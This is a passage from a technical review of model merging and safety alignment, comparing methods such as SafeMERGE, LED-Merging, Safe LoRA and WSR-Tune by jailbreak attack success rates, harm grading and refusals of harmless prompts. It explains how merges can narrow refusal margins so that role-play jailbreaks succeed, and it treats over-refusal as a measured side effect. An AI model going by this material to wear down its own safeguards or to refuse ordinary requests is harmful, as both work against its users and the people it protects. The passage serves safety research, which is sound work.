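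| Pre-trained share | Gemma: ToxiGen (higher is safer) | Gemma: IFEval | Gemma: MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 39.8 | 82.8 |
| 10% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 58.1 |
| 20% | 58.1 | 67.1 | 42.1 | 58.0 |
| 30% | 54.6 | 55.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 58.5 |
| 100% | 43.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 | 60.3 |

When blended with 10% of the pre-trained model, Gemma lost 65% of the ToxiGen difference between the two models but under 2% of the difference in instruction following. Qwen lost all of its ToxiGen advantage. Both response curves are unfavorable because the harm appears first. Someone checking only accuracy, calibration and instruction following would have considered the 10% blend an improvement with almost no downside.

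In the evaluation software that Hu, Minixhofer and Collier used, the standard version of ToxiGen tests whether a model can judge if a statement is hateful, not whether it refuses requests. The Gemma score was also almost exactly the same from the pre-trained model to the even blend, which could happen if those models gave the same answer every time. The drop may therefore reflect a loss of the ability to recognise hate speech, or to answer in the expected way, more than a new readiness to produce it. Peng and colleagues measured refusals in similar blends of the pre-trained Llama-2-7B and its chat version and found that they barely changed close to the chat model, so a blend can preserve one safety behaviour while badly damaging another.

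Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that such blends pose no new risk to the public, because anyone can already download the pre-trained model and a blend is at least as safe as that. The pre-trained model's availability is a fair point about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't help someone who uses the blend and expects it to behave like the aligned model. The arithmetic of blending doesn't guarantee that a blend is at least as safe as the pre-trained model, and their results don't quite support that claim. All nine Qwen blends scored slightly worse than the pre-trained model on ToxiGen. All nine Gemma blends scored slightly higher than either original model on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where lower is safer. The differences are small, and the researchers strongly advise full safety testing before anyone deploys a blend.

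### Broken text behind good averages

Merging can also degrade the text a model produces. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) studied merges meant to align models with people's differing preferences. They tested three merging methods on sixteen models: plain task arithmetic, TIES, and TIES combined with DARE. Some merges produced passages of degenerate text even though their overall performance seemed to improve. The models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so using a larger model does not guarantee that the problem will be avoided.

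Qing and colleagues tested both blends between models and merges that extrapolate beyond one of them. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier's results suggest that extrapolating is riskier than blending. When they scaled the full change from pre-trained to aligned Gemma by 1.1, the IFEval score was still 75.4%, but when they doubled the change, the score fell to 10.3%. Someone who adds a safety vector therefore can't keep scaling it up until the attack success rate reaches zero.

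Degenerate text also distorts safety scores. A judge that looks for harmful content can count gibberish as safe, while a keyword test like that of Peng and colleagues counts it as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. Peng and colleagues therefore checked that their models still wrote fluently when the attack rate was high. A merged model needs the same check on harmful prompts, because it might answer maths questions well and produce gibberish only where the two original models disagree.

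### What a good trade-off curve can hide

A merge can have the same attack success rate as its parent on direct requests even though it prefers refusing by a much smaller margin. In the invented example with "Sorry" and "Sure", the preference for refusing was 6 − 8λ. At λ = 0.5 the merge still refuses, but by 2 points instead of 6. A role-play or persuasive story that shifts the preference by 3 points toward complying would succeed against the merge but fail against the parent.

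Testers need to search for new attacks against the merge itself, because old jailbreaks are a poor test of this weakness. Peng and colleagues found that small random changes to a model's weights made many existing jailbreak prompts fail, because attackers had tuned those prompts to the exact original weights. A merge might therefore seem more resistant than its parent only because its weights are different.

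Over-refusal could also account for part of the apparent recovery. In an example from Thakkar and colleagues, a specialist model explained several ways to make a walkway slippery, while the MergeAlign version responded to the same question by warning that slippery walkways are dangerous. That warning is sensible if the person wants to hurt someone but unhelpful if they are building a film set. On a test with only harmful prompts, the merged model would score as safer in either case.

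A merge could pass all of these tests even if skill and safety depended on some of the same weights. In the earlier two-weight example where harm was −xy, a plain blend separated the traits although both the skill and the harm depended on x. Thresholds can also let a blend separate traits that share weights. A good curve shows only that the two behaviours can be separated on the tested prompts, at that dose and in that direction. Untested behaviours may fade at a different rate.

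Blending tests only one line through a space of billions of dimensions, so a poor trade-off along that line doesn't prove that safety and skill are entangled. Bhardwaj and colleagues' repair of the LoRA code specialist moved off the line, and it recovered 58% of the safety while keeping 71% of the skill gain. The failed Qwen maths merge improved in both safety and skill when Thakkar and colleagues thinned the vectors first. Proving entanglement would require ruling out the other directions too.

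## Is safety held in a part of the weights that can be selected on its own?

Blending a specialist model with its aligned parent shrinks all of the specialist's weight changes by the same proportion. If refusals depend mainly on certain layers, weights or directions, a developer could restore only those and leave the rest of the specialist unchanged. Several repair methods assume that such a part exists and can be found. These methods often do better than plain merging, but the most direct test of the assumption produced evidence against it.

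### The claim that safety weights are sparse

The idea goes back largely to *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei and colleagues, 2024), a study of pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. If removing a few weights stops a model from refusing harmful requests but leaves its other abilities intact, its refusals must have depended on those weights. Wei and colleagues concluded that the weights critical to safety are sparse, meaning they make up a small fraction of the total. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the papers that built a method on this finding.

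Pruning can show that a behaviour needs certain weights without finding every weight it depends on. Suppose a model refuses whenever the product of three weights is above 1. Setting any one of them to zero stops the refusals, but protecting only that weight may not preserve them, because fine-tuning can still change the other two.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze the most safety-relevant weights of a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B and trained the others on a new task to test directly whether this would protect safety. They then averaged the attack success rate over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

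| Share of weights frozen | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 34.0% |
| 30% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 18.4% |

Safety is somewhat concentrated in this model, since freezing the top tenth of the weights prevented more damage than freezing the next four tenths. But if that tenth alone produced the refusals, freezing it should have prevented nearly all of the damage. Part of the reduction in damage may also come from training fewer weights.

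Kim and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, an earlier method that freezes neurons critical to safety. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 54.4% after SN-Tune, compared with 9.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. They were testing a competing method and may not have used its best settings, but freezing the right neurons shouldn't make a model so much less safe than freezing none.

### Choosing layers by the direction of their updates

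Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for safety in directions rather than single weights. It treats each weight matrix that has a LoRA adapter separately:

1. Subtract the weights of the unaligned base model from those of the aligned model. The difference, V, is what alignment training changed.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Multiplying a fine-tuning update ΔW by C keeps the part that lies along directions V uses and drops the rest.
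3. Compute the cosine between ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW.

In an invented example, a matrix has only two weights, and alignment training changed only the first, so V = (1, 0). For the update (3, 4), CΔW is (3, 0) and the cosine is 0.6. With τ = 0.7, Safe LoRA would replace (3, 4) with (3, 0), but it would keep the update (4, 3), which has a cosine of 0.8.

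In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) kept the first three steps and changed the last. When the cosine is below τ, SafeMERGE mixes the specialist's update with the matching update from a safe adapter. They trained this adapter from the same parent on up to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The specialist's update made up 80% of the mix for the Llama models and 70% for Qwen-2.

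The cosine doesn't show whether an update strengthens alignment or undoes it. Its numerator, the sum of the squared entries of VᵀΔW divided by ‖V‖, is never negative, and reversing the sign of ΔW doesn't change the score. In the example, (−4, 3) scores 0.8, just like (4, 3), although it moves the first weight back towards its unaligned value. An exactly opposed update, −V, scores the same as V, although Djuhera and colleagues read a low score as a sign that an update is orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction. A high score shows only that fine-tuning and alignment training used the same directions.

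Even so, the method gives good results. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. They compared SafeMERGE with Safe LoRA and with their version of Farn and colleagues' method, a full merge of specialist and parent. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on the task, then the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of direct harmful requests.

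| Model and task | Parent | Specialist | Full merge | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B, maths | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, maths | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 |
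| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 64.5 / 8.1 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 72.2 / 8.1 |

Averaged over all eight combinations of model and task, the full merge had a skill retention of 0.71 and a safety recovery of 0.83. Safe LoRA had 1.06 and 0.56, and SafeMERGE had 1.07 and 1.44. SafeMERGE's advantage over the full merge is clearest on the medical Llama-2, where both methods gave 8.1% harmful answers, but SafeMERGE kept 98% of the medical gain and the full merge kept 53%.

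The SafeMERGE maths model's safety recovery of 1.44 can't come from the parent alone, because the model answered only 8.2% of the requests harmfully, while the Qwen-2 parent answered 18.2% harmfully. The extra safety came from the safe adapter, which at its best brought Qwen-2 down to 6.8%. The full merge used the plain parent instead, so the two methods differ both in which matrices they repair and in what they repair them with. None of the benchmarks measures over-refusal, which training on refusals could well have increased.

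The experiments that vary the threshold τ better show the value of selection, because they keep the safe adapter the same. Raising τ makes SafeMERGE repair more matrices, until at τ = 1 it merges all of them with the safe adapter. As τ rose, safety improved and task accuracy fell. Repairing as few as eight matrices made the models much safer. Djuhera and colleagues preferred settings that repaired 28 of 64 matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Repairing about half of an adapter therefore reduces task accuracy less than repairing all of it, but that might be true of almost any half.

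They also tried choosing matrices by the Euclidean distance of the update instead of its direction. For the Llama-3.1 maths model, this gave 42.1% accuracy and 17.4% harmful answers, much worse than the 78.5% and 8.8% with the cosine. The selection rule therefore matters, but 42.1% is also far below the parent's 73.8%, so the distance rule introduced a fault that neither original model had. That makes it a poor baseline for judging whether the cosine identifies the matrices that hold safety.

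### Choosing individual weights

LED-Merging (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects individual weights, which its developers call neurons. It combines a safety-trained model with specialists that share its base model. The method needs a small set of questions and answers for each task, including safety, and has three steps.

- **Location.** Score every weight by the size of the weight times its gradient, and keep the top share. The score estimates how much the loss on that task would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 scores 1, while a weight of 3 with a gradient of 0.1 scores only 0.3.
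- **Election.** Do this in both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and keep only the weights on both lists.
- **Disjoint merging.** Drop every weight that more than one task has elected. Add the remaining entries of each task vector to the base model.

Suppose LED-Merging elects weights 1 to 4 from the safety model and weights 3 to 5 from the maths model. The merged model takes weights 1 and 2 from the safety model and weight 5 from the maths model. Weights 3 and 4 were elected from both, so LED-Merging discards both models' changes and uses the base model's values. TIES would instead resolve the conflict by the size of the changes.

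The best results were for code. Ma and colleagues merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a model specialized for code and tested safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and programming on HumanEvalPack.

| Model | Attack success rate | Programming score | Skill retention | Safety recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned parent | 21.5% | 3.7% | 0 | 1 |
| Code specialist | 61.3% | 42.7% | 1 | 0 |
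| Plain addition | 38.0% | 18.9% | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| TIES | 45.0% | 33.5% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Model Stock | 17.3% | 39.0% | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| LED-Merging | 14.8% | 37.8% | 0.87 | 1.17 |

LED-Merging did far better than plain addition and TIES, but Model Stock nearly matched it without looking for safety weights. Model Stock averages the fine-tuned models and pulls the result back towards the base model, so locating the safety weights can't be the main reason for success here. The parent model's programming score of 3.7% is also suspiciously low, probably because the scorer couldn't parse its answers, and a low starting score inflates retention for every method.

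The merged models did poorly at maths. On the harder of two maths tests, the Llama-3 parent scored 24.6% and the maths specialist 36.7%, while LED-Merging scored 16.1% and plain addition 16.8%, both below the parent. The attack success rate was 21.0% with LED-Merging and 26.5% with plain addition, so selection did help safety. In merges of three 13-billion-parameter models, LED-Merging had an attack success rate of only 4%, but it scored below both the general model and the maths specialist on GSM8K.

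An ablation on Mistral-7B, which removes one step at a time, gives the best view of what LED-Merging does.

| Version | Attack success rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned parent | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Maths specialist | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| LED-Merging without the disjoint step | 63.0% | 72.9% |
| Full LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% |
| Full method, electing by the fine-tuned model only | 58.0% | 54.1% |
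| Full method, electing by the base model only | 35.3% | 50.6% |

Without the disjoint step, the merged model kept 90% of the maths gain but answered most harmful requests. With it, the attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but the maths gain almost disappeared. The weights elected for both tasks evidently carried the maths skill, which is consistent with entanglement at the level of single weights. The other election rules show some selectivity, since they changed safety a great deal and maths very little, but by then there was hardly any maths gain left to lose.

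The 16% is also puzzling because both original models answered about half of the harmful requests, so the merged model could not have inherited its 84% refusal rate from either. The merge resets many weights to their values in a base model that had no chat training, which may have made the merged model less able to answer requests of any kind. Ma and colleagues left out the safety scores of other merges that had stopped following instructions, but their tests include no harmless requests that would show whether this one had become overcautious.

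When the weights were chosen at random instead, the merged model scored 25.6% on GSM8K and followed instructions so badly that its safety was not scored. Importance scores therefore identify weights that a model needs to work, but this comparison can't show whether those weights are specifically related to safety.

Ma and colleagues also measured the overlap between the top 20% of safety weights and the top 20% of maths or code weights. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of that length would share 4% of all weights and cover 36% between them, giving an index of about 0.11. The overlap was substantial in most layers of Llama-3-8B, and larger in the attention layers than in the others.

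### Separating two kinds of refusal

The same technique has worked on a different conflict, between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. SafePatching, by Zhao and colleagues, trains two copies of an aligned model on the same harmful answers, one to make them less likely and the other to make them more likely. The second copy loses its refusals, including the unnecessary ones. Subtracting the original model's weights from those of each copy gives a safety patch and an over-refusal patch, respectively.

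At the first training step, the safety patch and the over-refusal patch are exact opposites, because one copy of the model moves up the gradient and the other moves down it. Adding them in full and in equal amounts would cancel both. SafePatching therefore keeps the weights that score highest for the safety patch but not for the over-refusal patch, adds a random selection of the other entries from each patch, and scales up what is left.

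| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success rate, unseen requests | Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0% | 8.0% | 40.4 |
| Safety training alone (gradient ascent) | 10.0% | 35.2% | 39.0 |
| SafePatching | 7.5% | 3.3% | 40.4 |

The attack success rate here is an average over four kinds of jailbreak. SafePatching made the model both safer and less overcautious, whereas the safety training alone more than quadrupled the refusals of harmless prompts. This is good evidence that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts can be at least partly separated. It is weaker evidence about repairing a specialist model, because SafePatching starts from a model that still has its safety training and adds no new skill.

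### Testing the subspace itself

In all of these experiments, researchers judged a selection by the model it produced. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether the supposed safety directions are more related to safety than other directions are, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They began with the same difference as Safe LoRA, aligned weights minus base weights. In a second version, they replaced the aligned model with a base model that they had trained only on safe answers. A singular value decomposition splits such a difference into directions and orders them by how much of the change each accounts for. With the leading k directions as the columns of a matrix U, the projection onto them is:

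P = UUᵀ

The projection P splits a fine-tuning update Δ into PΔ, the part inside the candidate safety subspace, and Δ − PΔ, the part outside it. For example, if the subspace is the first axis in two dimensions, the update (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 4). Unlike Safe LoRA's C, P does not rescale either part.

Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on 20,000 maths problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, and on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data. They then kept or removed the part of each update inside the subspace. As controls, they repeated this with randomly chosen directions from the same difference and with the leading directions of a random matrix. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

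The share of an update's squared length inside the subspace was about the same for maths, harmful data and the random controls. If the subspace were specific to safety, that share should have been larger for harmful data than for maths. The leading directions affected behaviour more than random ones, but they amplified both maths learning and harmful learning.

The table covers models trained on the mixture, with the researchers keeping only half of the possible directions. Each cell gives maths accuracy and the harmfulness score.

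| Model | Aligned parent | Random half | Leading half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 52% / 1.68 | 55% / 1.80 | 60% / 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% / 1.47 | 64% / 1.57 | 65% / 1.69 | 73% / 1.99 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% / 1.30 | 75% / 1.48 | 75% / 1.60 | 81% / 1.96 |

If the harmfulness score is used instead of attack success rate, retention and recovery add up to 1.21, 0.91 and 0.69 for the leading half, and 1.17, 1.06 and 0.87 for the random half. Keeping the "safety" directions would therefore have worked no better overall than choosing directions at random. In the 7B model, the leading half raised harmfulness more than the random half did, with the same maths accuracy. This could be a sign of something specific to harm, but it could easily be noise, because one percentage point of accuracy changes retention in that model by 0.14.

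Removing the leading directions was no more selective. Maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together as the researchers removed more of the update. Maths accuracy fell faster than it did when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. They repeated the analysis on individual layers and on a model safety-tuned with a different method, and got the same result.

Ponkshe and colleagues also checked whether safety might lie in some other set of shared directions. They took the leading directions of two updates, Q₁ and Q₂, with k₁ and k₂ directions in a space of d dimensions, and computed:

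overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Two random sets have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, two sets of 10 directions in 100 dimensions that share three directions and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.3, compared with 0.1 by chance.

Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so if there were a common safety subspace, their updates should overlap heavily. But the largest overlap was between maths and harmful updates in the aligned models, and between maths and safety updates in the safety-tuned models. Harmful prompts and maths prompts also produced overlapping internal activity, sometimes with more overlap than between two sets of harmful prompts.

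The overlap results are weaker evidence than the projections. The maths and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same laboratory's training set-up, which could make them similar for reasons unrelated to their content. The subspaces are also broad, and even the smallest that the researchers tested, 1% of the directions, contains 40 directions in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. A single safety direction could easily go unnoticed among them, particularly since alignment training teaches a model much besides refusing.

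### A direction that leads back

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, found evidence for a much narrower direction, defined by a model's training history. They argue that the large early phases of training set a model's dominant behaviour and that alignment moves it only a short way from that behaviour. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, tends to move the model partway back.

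During fine-tuning, the model's internal activity shifted partly along a reversion direction, which points back towards the earlier behaviour. The cosine between the shift and this direction was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20, when about 42% of the shift's squared length lay along the direction. In all 24 combinations of run and step, the cosine was higher than for 99% of random directions. This test is easy to pass, because a model's activity usually varies much more in some directions than in others.

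Blocking movement along the direction is a stronger test. After 100 steps, this changed the cosine from 0.648 to −0.211 and cut harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that it is the only safety direction. But for early fine-tuning in their set-up, controlling this one direction could separate safety from task learning to a useful degree.

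*AsFT*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, reports a seemingly opposite finding, that weight changes at right angles to the difference between aligned and unaligned models quickly damage safety. Both findings can be true, because a model can lose its refusals either by reversing the change that alignment made or by moving at right angles to it. The earlier finding also concerns internal activity rather than weights. The AsFT method penalises changes at right angles, which can reduce task accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 5.3%, compared with 20.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, but maths accuracy was 19.7% instead of 41.2%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it neither reduced accuracy nor improved safety.

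*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* offers a possible mechanism for the return to pre-trained behaviour. Its loss-curvature experiments fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and then trained it on pre-training data again. The loss on the fine-tuned behaviour curved sharply along the direction of these later updates, and more sharply when the fine-tuning data was more concentrated. Such curvature would let even short steps in that direction erase what fine-tuning had taught. Whether the same holds for refusals in models a hundred times larger is an open question.

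### Changing the coordinates

Even if no group of weights belongs to safety alone, a combination of weights might. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both 0 in the parent. Its skill at the task equals x, and fine-tuning pushes x toward 1. Any change in x + y weakens its refusals.

| What the developer does | Final weights | Skill | Change in x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains freely | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
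| Freezes x | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Freezes y | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Freezes x + y | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Trains freely, then removes the change in x + y | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

Freezing either weight alone fails, because x affects both traits and y affects refusals. Freezing their sum works perfectly, because training can still raise x and lower y by the same amount. The large overlap that Ma and colleagues found between safety weights and skill weights therefore doesn't prove that safety and skill are entangled.

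The methods in the last two rows of the table protect the same direction, but removing the harmful component after training loses half the skill, while blocking it during training loses none. This may partly explain why Ponkshe and colleagues lost skill when they filtered finished updates, while Poppi and Lukas lost hardly any when they blocked a direction during training. Doubling the filtered update would restore the skill in this simple case, but it is not guaranteed to do so in real models.

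WSR-Tune, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, looks for suitable combinations. It runs harmful requests with safe refusals through the model and records the activity that enters each weight matrix W. The main directions of that activity become the columns of a matrix U, and the new coordinates are:

W̃ = WU

The model computes exactly what it did before, but each coordinate now stands for a combination of the original weights. WSR-Tune then freezes the 10% of coordinates with the largest gradients on the safety data and trains the others. It is a fine-tuning method, so it can't repair an already trained specialist.

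In the Llama-2-7B experiment with 10% of the weights frozen, changing the coordinates lowered the attack success rate from 34.0% to 14.7%, which is lower than the rate from freezing half of the original weights. The benefit was much smaller in the ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success rate | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important original weights frozen | 9.2% | 40.4% |
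| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing important weights in their original coordinates. Using the new coordinates lowered the attack success rate by another 2.3 percentage points but reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. The gains varied between models. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, WSR-Tune lowered the attack success rate from 10.0% to 1.4% and was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. On Gemma-2-9B, which had lost little safety, the rate fell only from 5.4% to 5.0%.

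Freezing 1% of the new coordinates protected Llama-2-7B-Chat as well as freezing 10%, with attack success rates of 6.8% and 6.9%. Safety may be concentrated in very few coordinates, or freezing may have contributed little and the change of coordinates may itself have protected the model. An optimiser such as Adam scales the step for each coordinate separately, so it takes a different path after a change of coordinates even when it can train all of them. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would distinguish these explanations.

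### What would settle the disagreement

The success of SafeMERGE is compatible with the negative result of Ponkshe and colleagues, because a selection rule can improve a trade-off without finding anything specific to safety. In an invented example, an adapter has 64 matrices. The specialist model scores complying with a harmful request 2 points above refusing, and the right answer to a maths problem 3 points above a wrong one. Repairing any one matrix moves the first margin 0.1 points towards refusing and lowers the second by 0.05 points.

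| Matrices repaired | Preference for refusing | Preference for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 3 |
| Any 28 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| All 64 | 4.4 | −0.2 |

Repairing 28 of the 64 matrices gives a model that refuses the request and solves the problem, while repairing all 64 destroys the maths skill. Because the matrices are identical, the benefit comes entirely from how many are repaired. A researcher who had chosen the 28 by a safety score might wrongly credit the score.

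The deciding control for SafeMERGE is to repair the same number of randomly chosen matrices, with the same safe adapter and mixing weight. The random selections should also match the cosine rule's selection in the mix of matrix types and the size of the updates, since larger updates probably matter more. One random draw isn't enough. If the cosine rule chose no better than chance, it would beat all 19 of 19 random draws only one time in 20, so beating all 19 would be reasonable evidence that it picks the right matrices.

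If the random choices did equally well, a developer could drop the safety subspace and tune only how much to repair. If the cosine rule did better, a second control would still be needed to show that its subspace is related to safety. This control would compute the same cosine with a subspace from maths training or from a random matrix. If the rule chose equally well with the maths subspace, it would be picking out matrices that are sensitive in general, much as the leading directions in the projection experiments were. It could still be useful for choosing matrices, even though its subspace wouldn't be specific to safety.

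For LED-Merging, a random choice of weights has to leave the merged model fluent enough to be scored for safety. Researchers could do this by drawing at random from weights with similar importance for general text. They could also assign each disputed weight at random to the safety model or the maths model, instead of resetting it, to see how much of the lost maths skill is due to the reset.

These controls would not settle whether safety and skill can be separated at all, because Ponkshe and colleagues tested linear subspaces and the separation might follow a curve. Suppose x is skill, y is another coordinate of the weights, and refusals stay intact only where y = x². No straight line from the parent model at (0, 0) stays on that curve, so every linear filter would weaken either refusals or skill at some point along the line. A training method that adjusted y as x grew could still reach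 (1, 1) with both intact.

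## Which safety behaviours survive a merge, and which are lost?

Most of the experiments so far measured safety only as the share of harmful requests that a model answers. A merged model can keep that share low and still lose another safety behaviour, such as the ability to tell how harmful a request is. It can also stop giving alarming answers to general questions while still giving the dangerous medical advice it was trained on. Two papers from 2026 measured these behaviours separately.

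### Refusal survived and harm grading didn't

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small open model from Google. They trained one copy to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, using about 9,000 examples from the CARES benchmark, and the other to refuse jailbreaks, using about 262,000 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset. They then merged the two copies in equal shares, using four methods.

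| Model | Harm grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Slerp | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Plain averaging kept 88% of the refusal specialist's gain over the original model but only 16% of the grading specialist's. Using DARE and TIES together kept 95% of the refusal gain and under 1% of the grading gain. The merged models also refused between 19% and 27% of benign prompts, compared with 7% for the original Gemma. Slerp was effectively plain averaging here, because the models' weights were so nearly parallel that the merging software defaulted to it.

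Choosing among the four grades at random would give a grading score of about 25%, but the original Gemma scored 0.3% and no merge reached 13%, which suggests that the models often gave no grade at all. One specialist had learned to answer harmful prompts with a grade and the other with a refusal, and these are conflicting conventions in Gilestro's sense. Some of the loss may therefore be in the answer format rather than the judgement behind it.

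A model can also detect harm without acting on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found separate internal directions for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing its judgement of harm. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely affected that judgement. A merge that no longer states a grade might therefore still represent how harmful a prompt is. Researchers could test this by training a simple classifier on the merge's internal states, though telling four levels of harm apart is harder than telling harmful from harmless.

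### Did the larger weight change win?

Choudhary and colleagues ruled out strongly opposed directions as the cause because the two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011. They point instead to the difference in the vectors' lengths. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector (0.84 to 1.41, compared with 0.20 to 0.35).

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give a short formula for this situation. If two task vectors are at right angles and the shorter is δ times as long as the longer, their sum has these cosines with each:

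cos(sum, longer) = 1/√(1 + δ²)

cos(sum, shorter) = δ/√(1 + δ²)

If the refusal vector is 4.5 times as long as the grading vector, δ is 0.22. The merge's total change then has a cosine of 0.98 with the refusal vector and 0.22 with the grading vector, so it points almost entirely towards refusal.

Yoshida and colleagues also tested the effect of vector size directly, in an image model with eight recognition tasks. They raised the learning rate for one task at a time, which made that task's vector five to seven times longer. Average accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with plain addition, and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES. TIES is especially sensitive to size because it resolves conflicts over a weight's sign in favour of the larger change. In the Gemma merges, it resolved 73.5% of those conflicts in favour of the refusal vector.

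In plain averaging, the refusal vector's length doesn't by itself explain damage to the grading skill. Suppose the grading vector is (1, 0) and the refusal vector is (0, 4.5). Their average is (0.5, 2.25), so the first weight changes by 0.5, the same as if the refusal vector were zero. The refusal vector can only do damage through an interaction, such as the cross term between two weight changes, or by making refusal the stronger of two competing replies. The grading skill might also fail at half strength even without the refusal vector. Adding half of the grading vector alone to the original Gemma would test this.

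As a different control, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples, to match the grading specialist, and repeated the merges. The retraining cut the number of large weight changes in the refusal vector about fortyfold.

| Model | Grading, full data | Grading, matched data | Refusal, full data | Refusal, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 0.4% | 88.0% | 77.0% |
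| Plain averaging | 12.7% | 10.5% | 81.1% | 58.8% |
| Slerp | 12.9% | 10.5% | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 0.4% | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 20.0% | 85.3% | 29.2% |

If vector size alone explained the losses, grading should have recovered once the refusal vector was smaller. It recovered somewhat with DARE and TIES, though refusals fell sharply, and got slightly worse with the other methods. Choudhary and colleagues read the run as causal support for the size explanation, but the results support it better for refusal than for grading. Under plain averaging, refusal fell by 7 percentage points with the full-data refusal specialist and by 18 with the matched one, so a larger vector did protect refusal. But something else must have destroyed the grading under plain averaging.

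The matched specialist also refused less often to begin with, at 77% instead of 88%, so the run changed the strength of the behaviour as well as the size of the vector. As a test, Choudhary and colleagues suggest scaling the original vectors to equal length before merging, but Yoshida and colleagues warn that simply rescaling a task vector can badly damage the skill it carries. They found it better to shrink the longer vector than to stretch the shorter one, and used a little further training to restore what was lost in shrinking.

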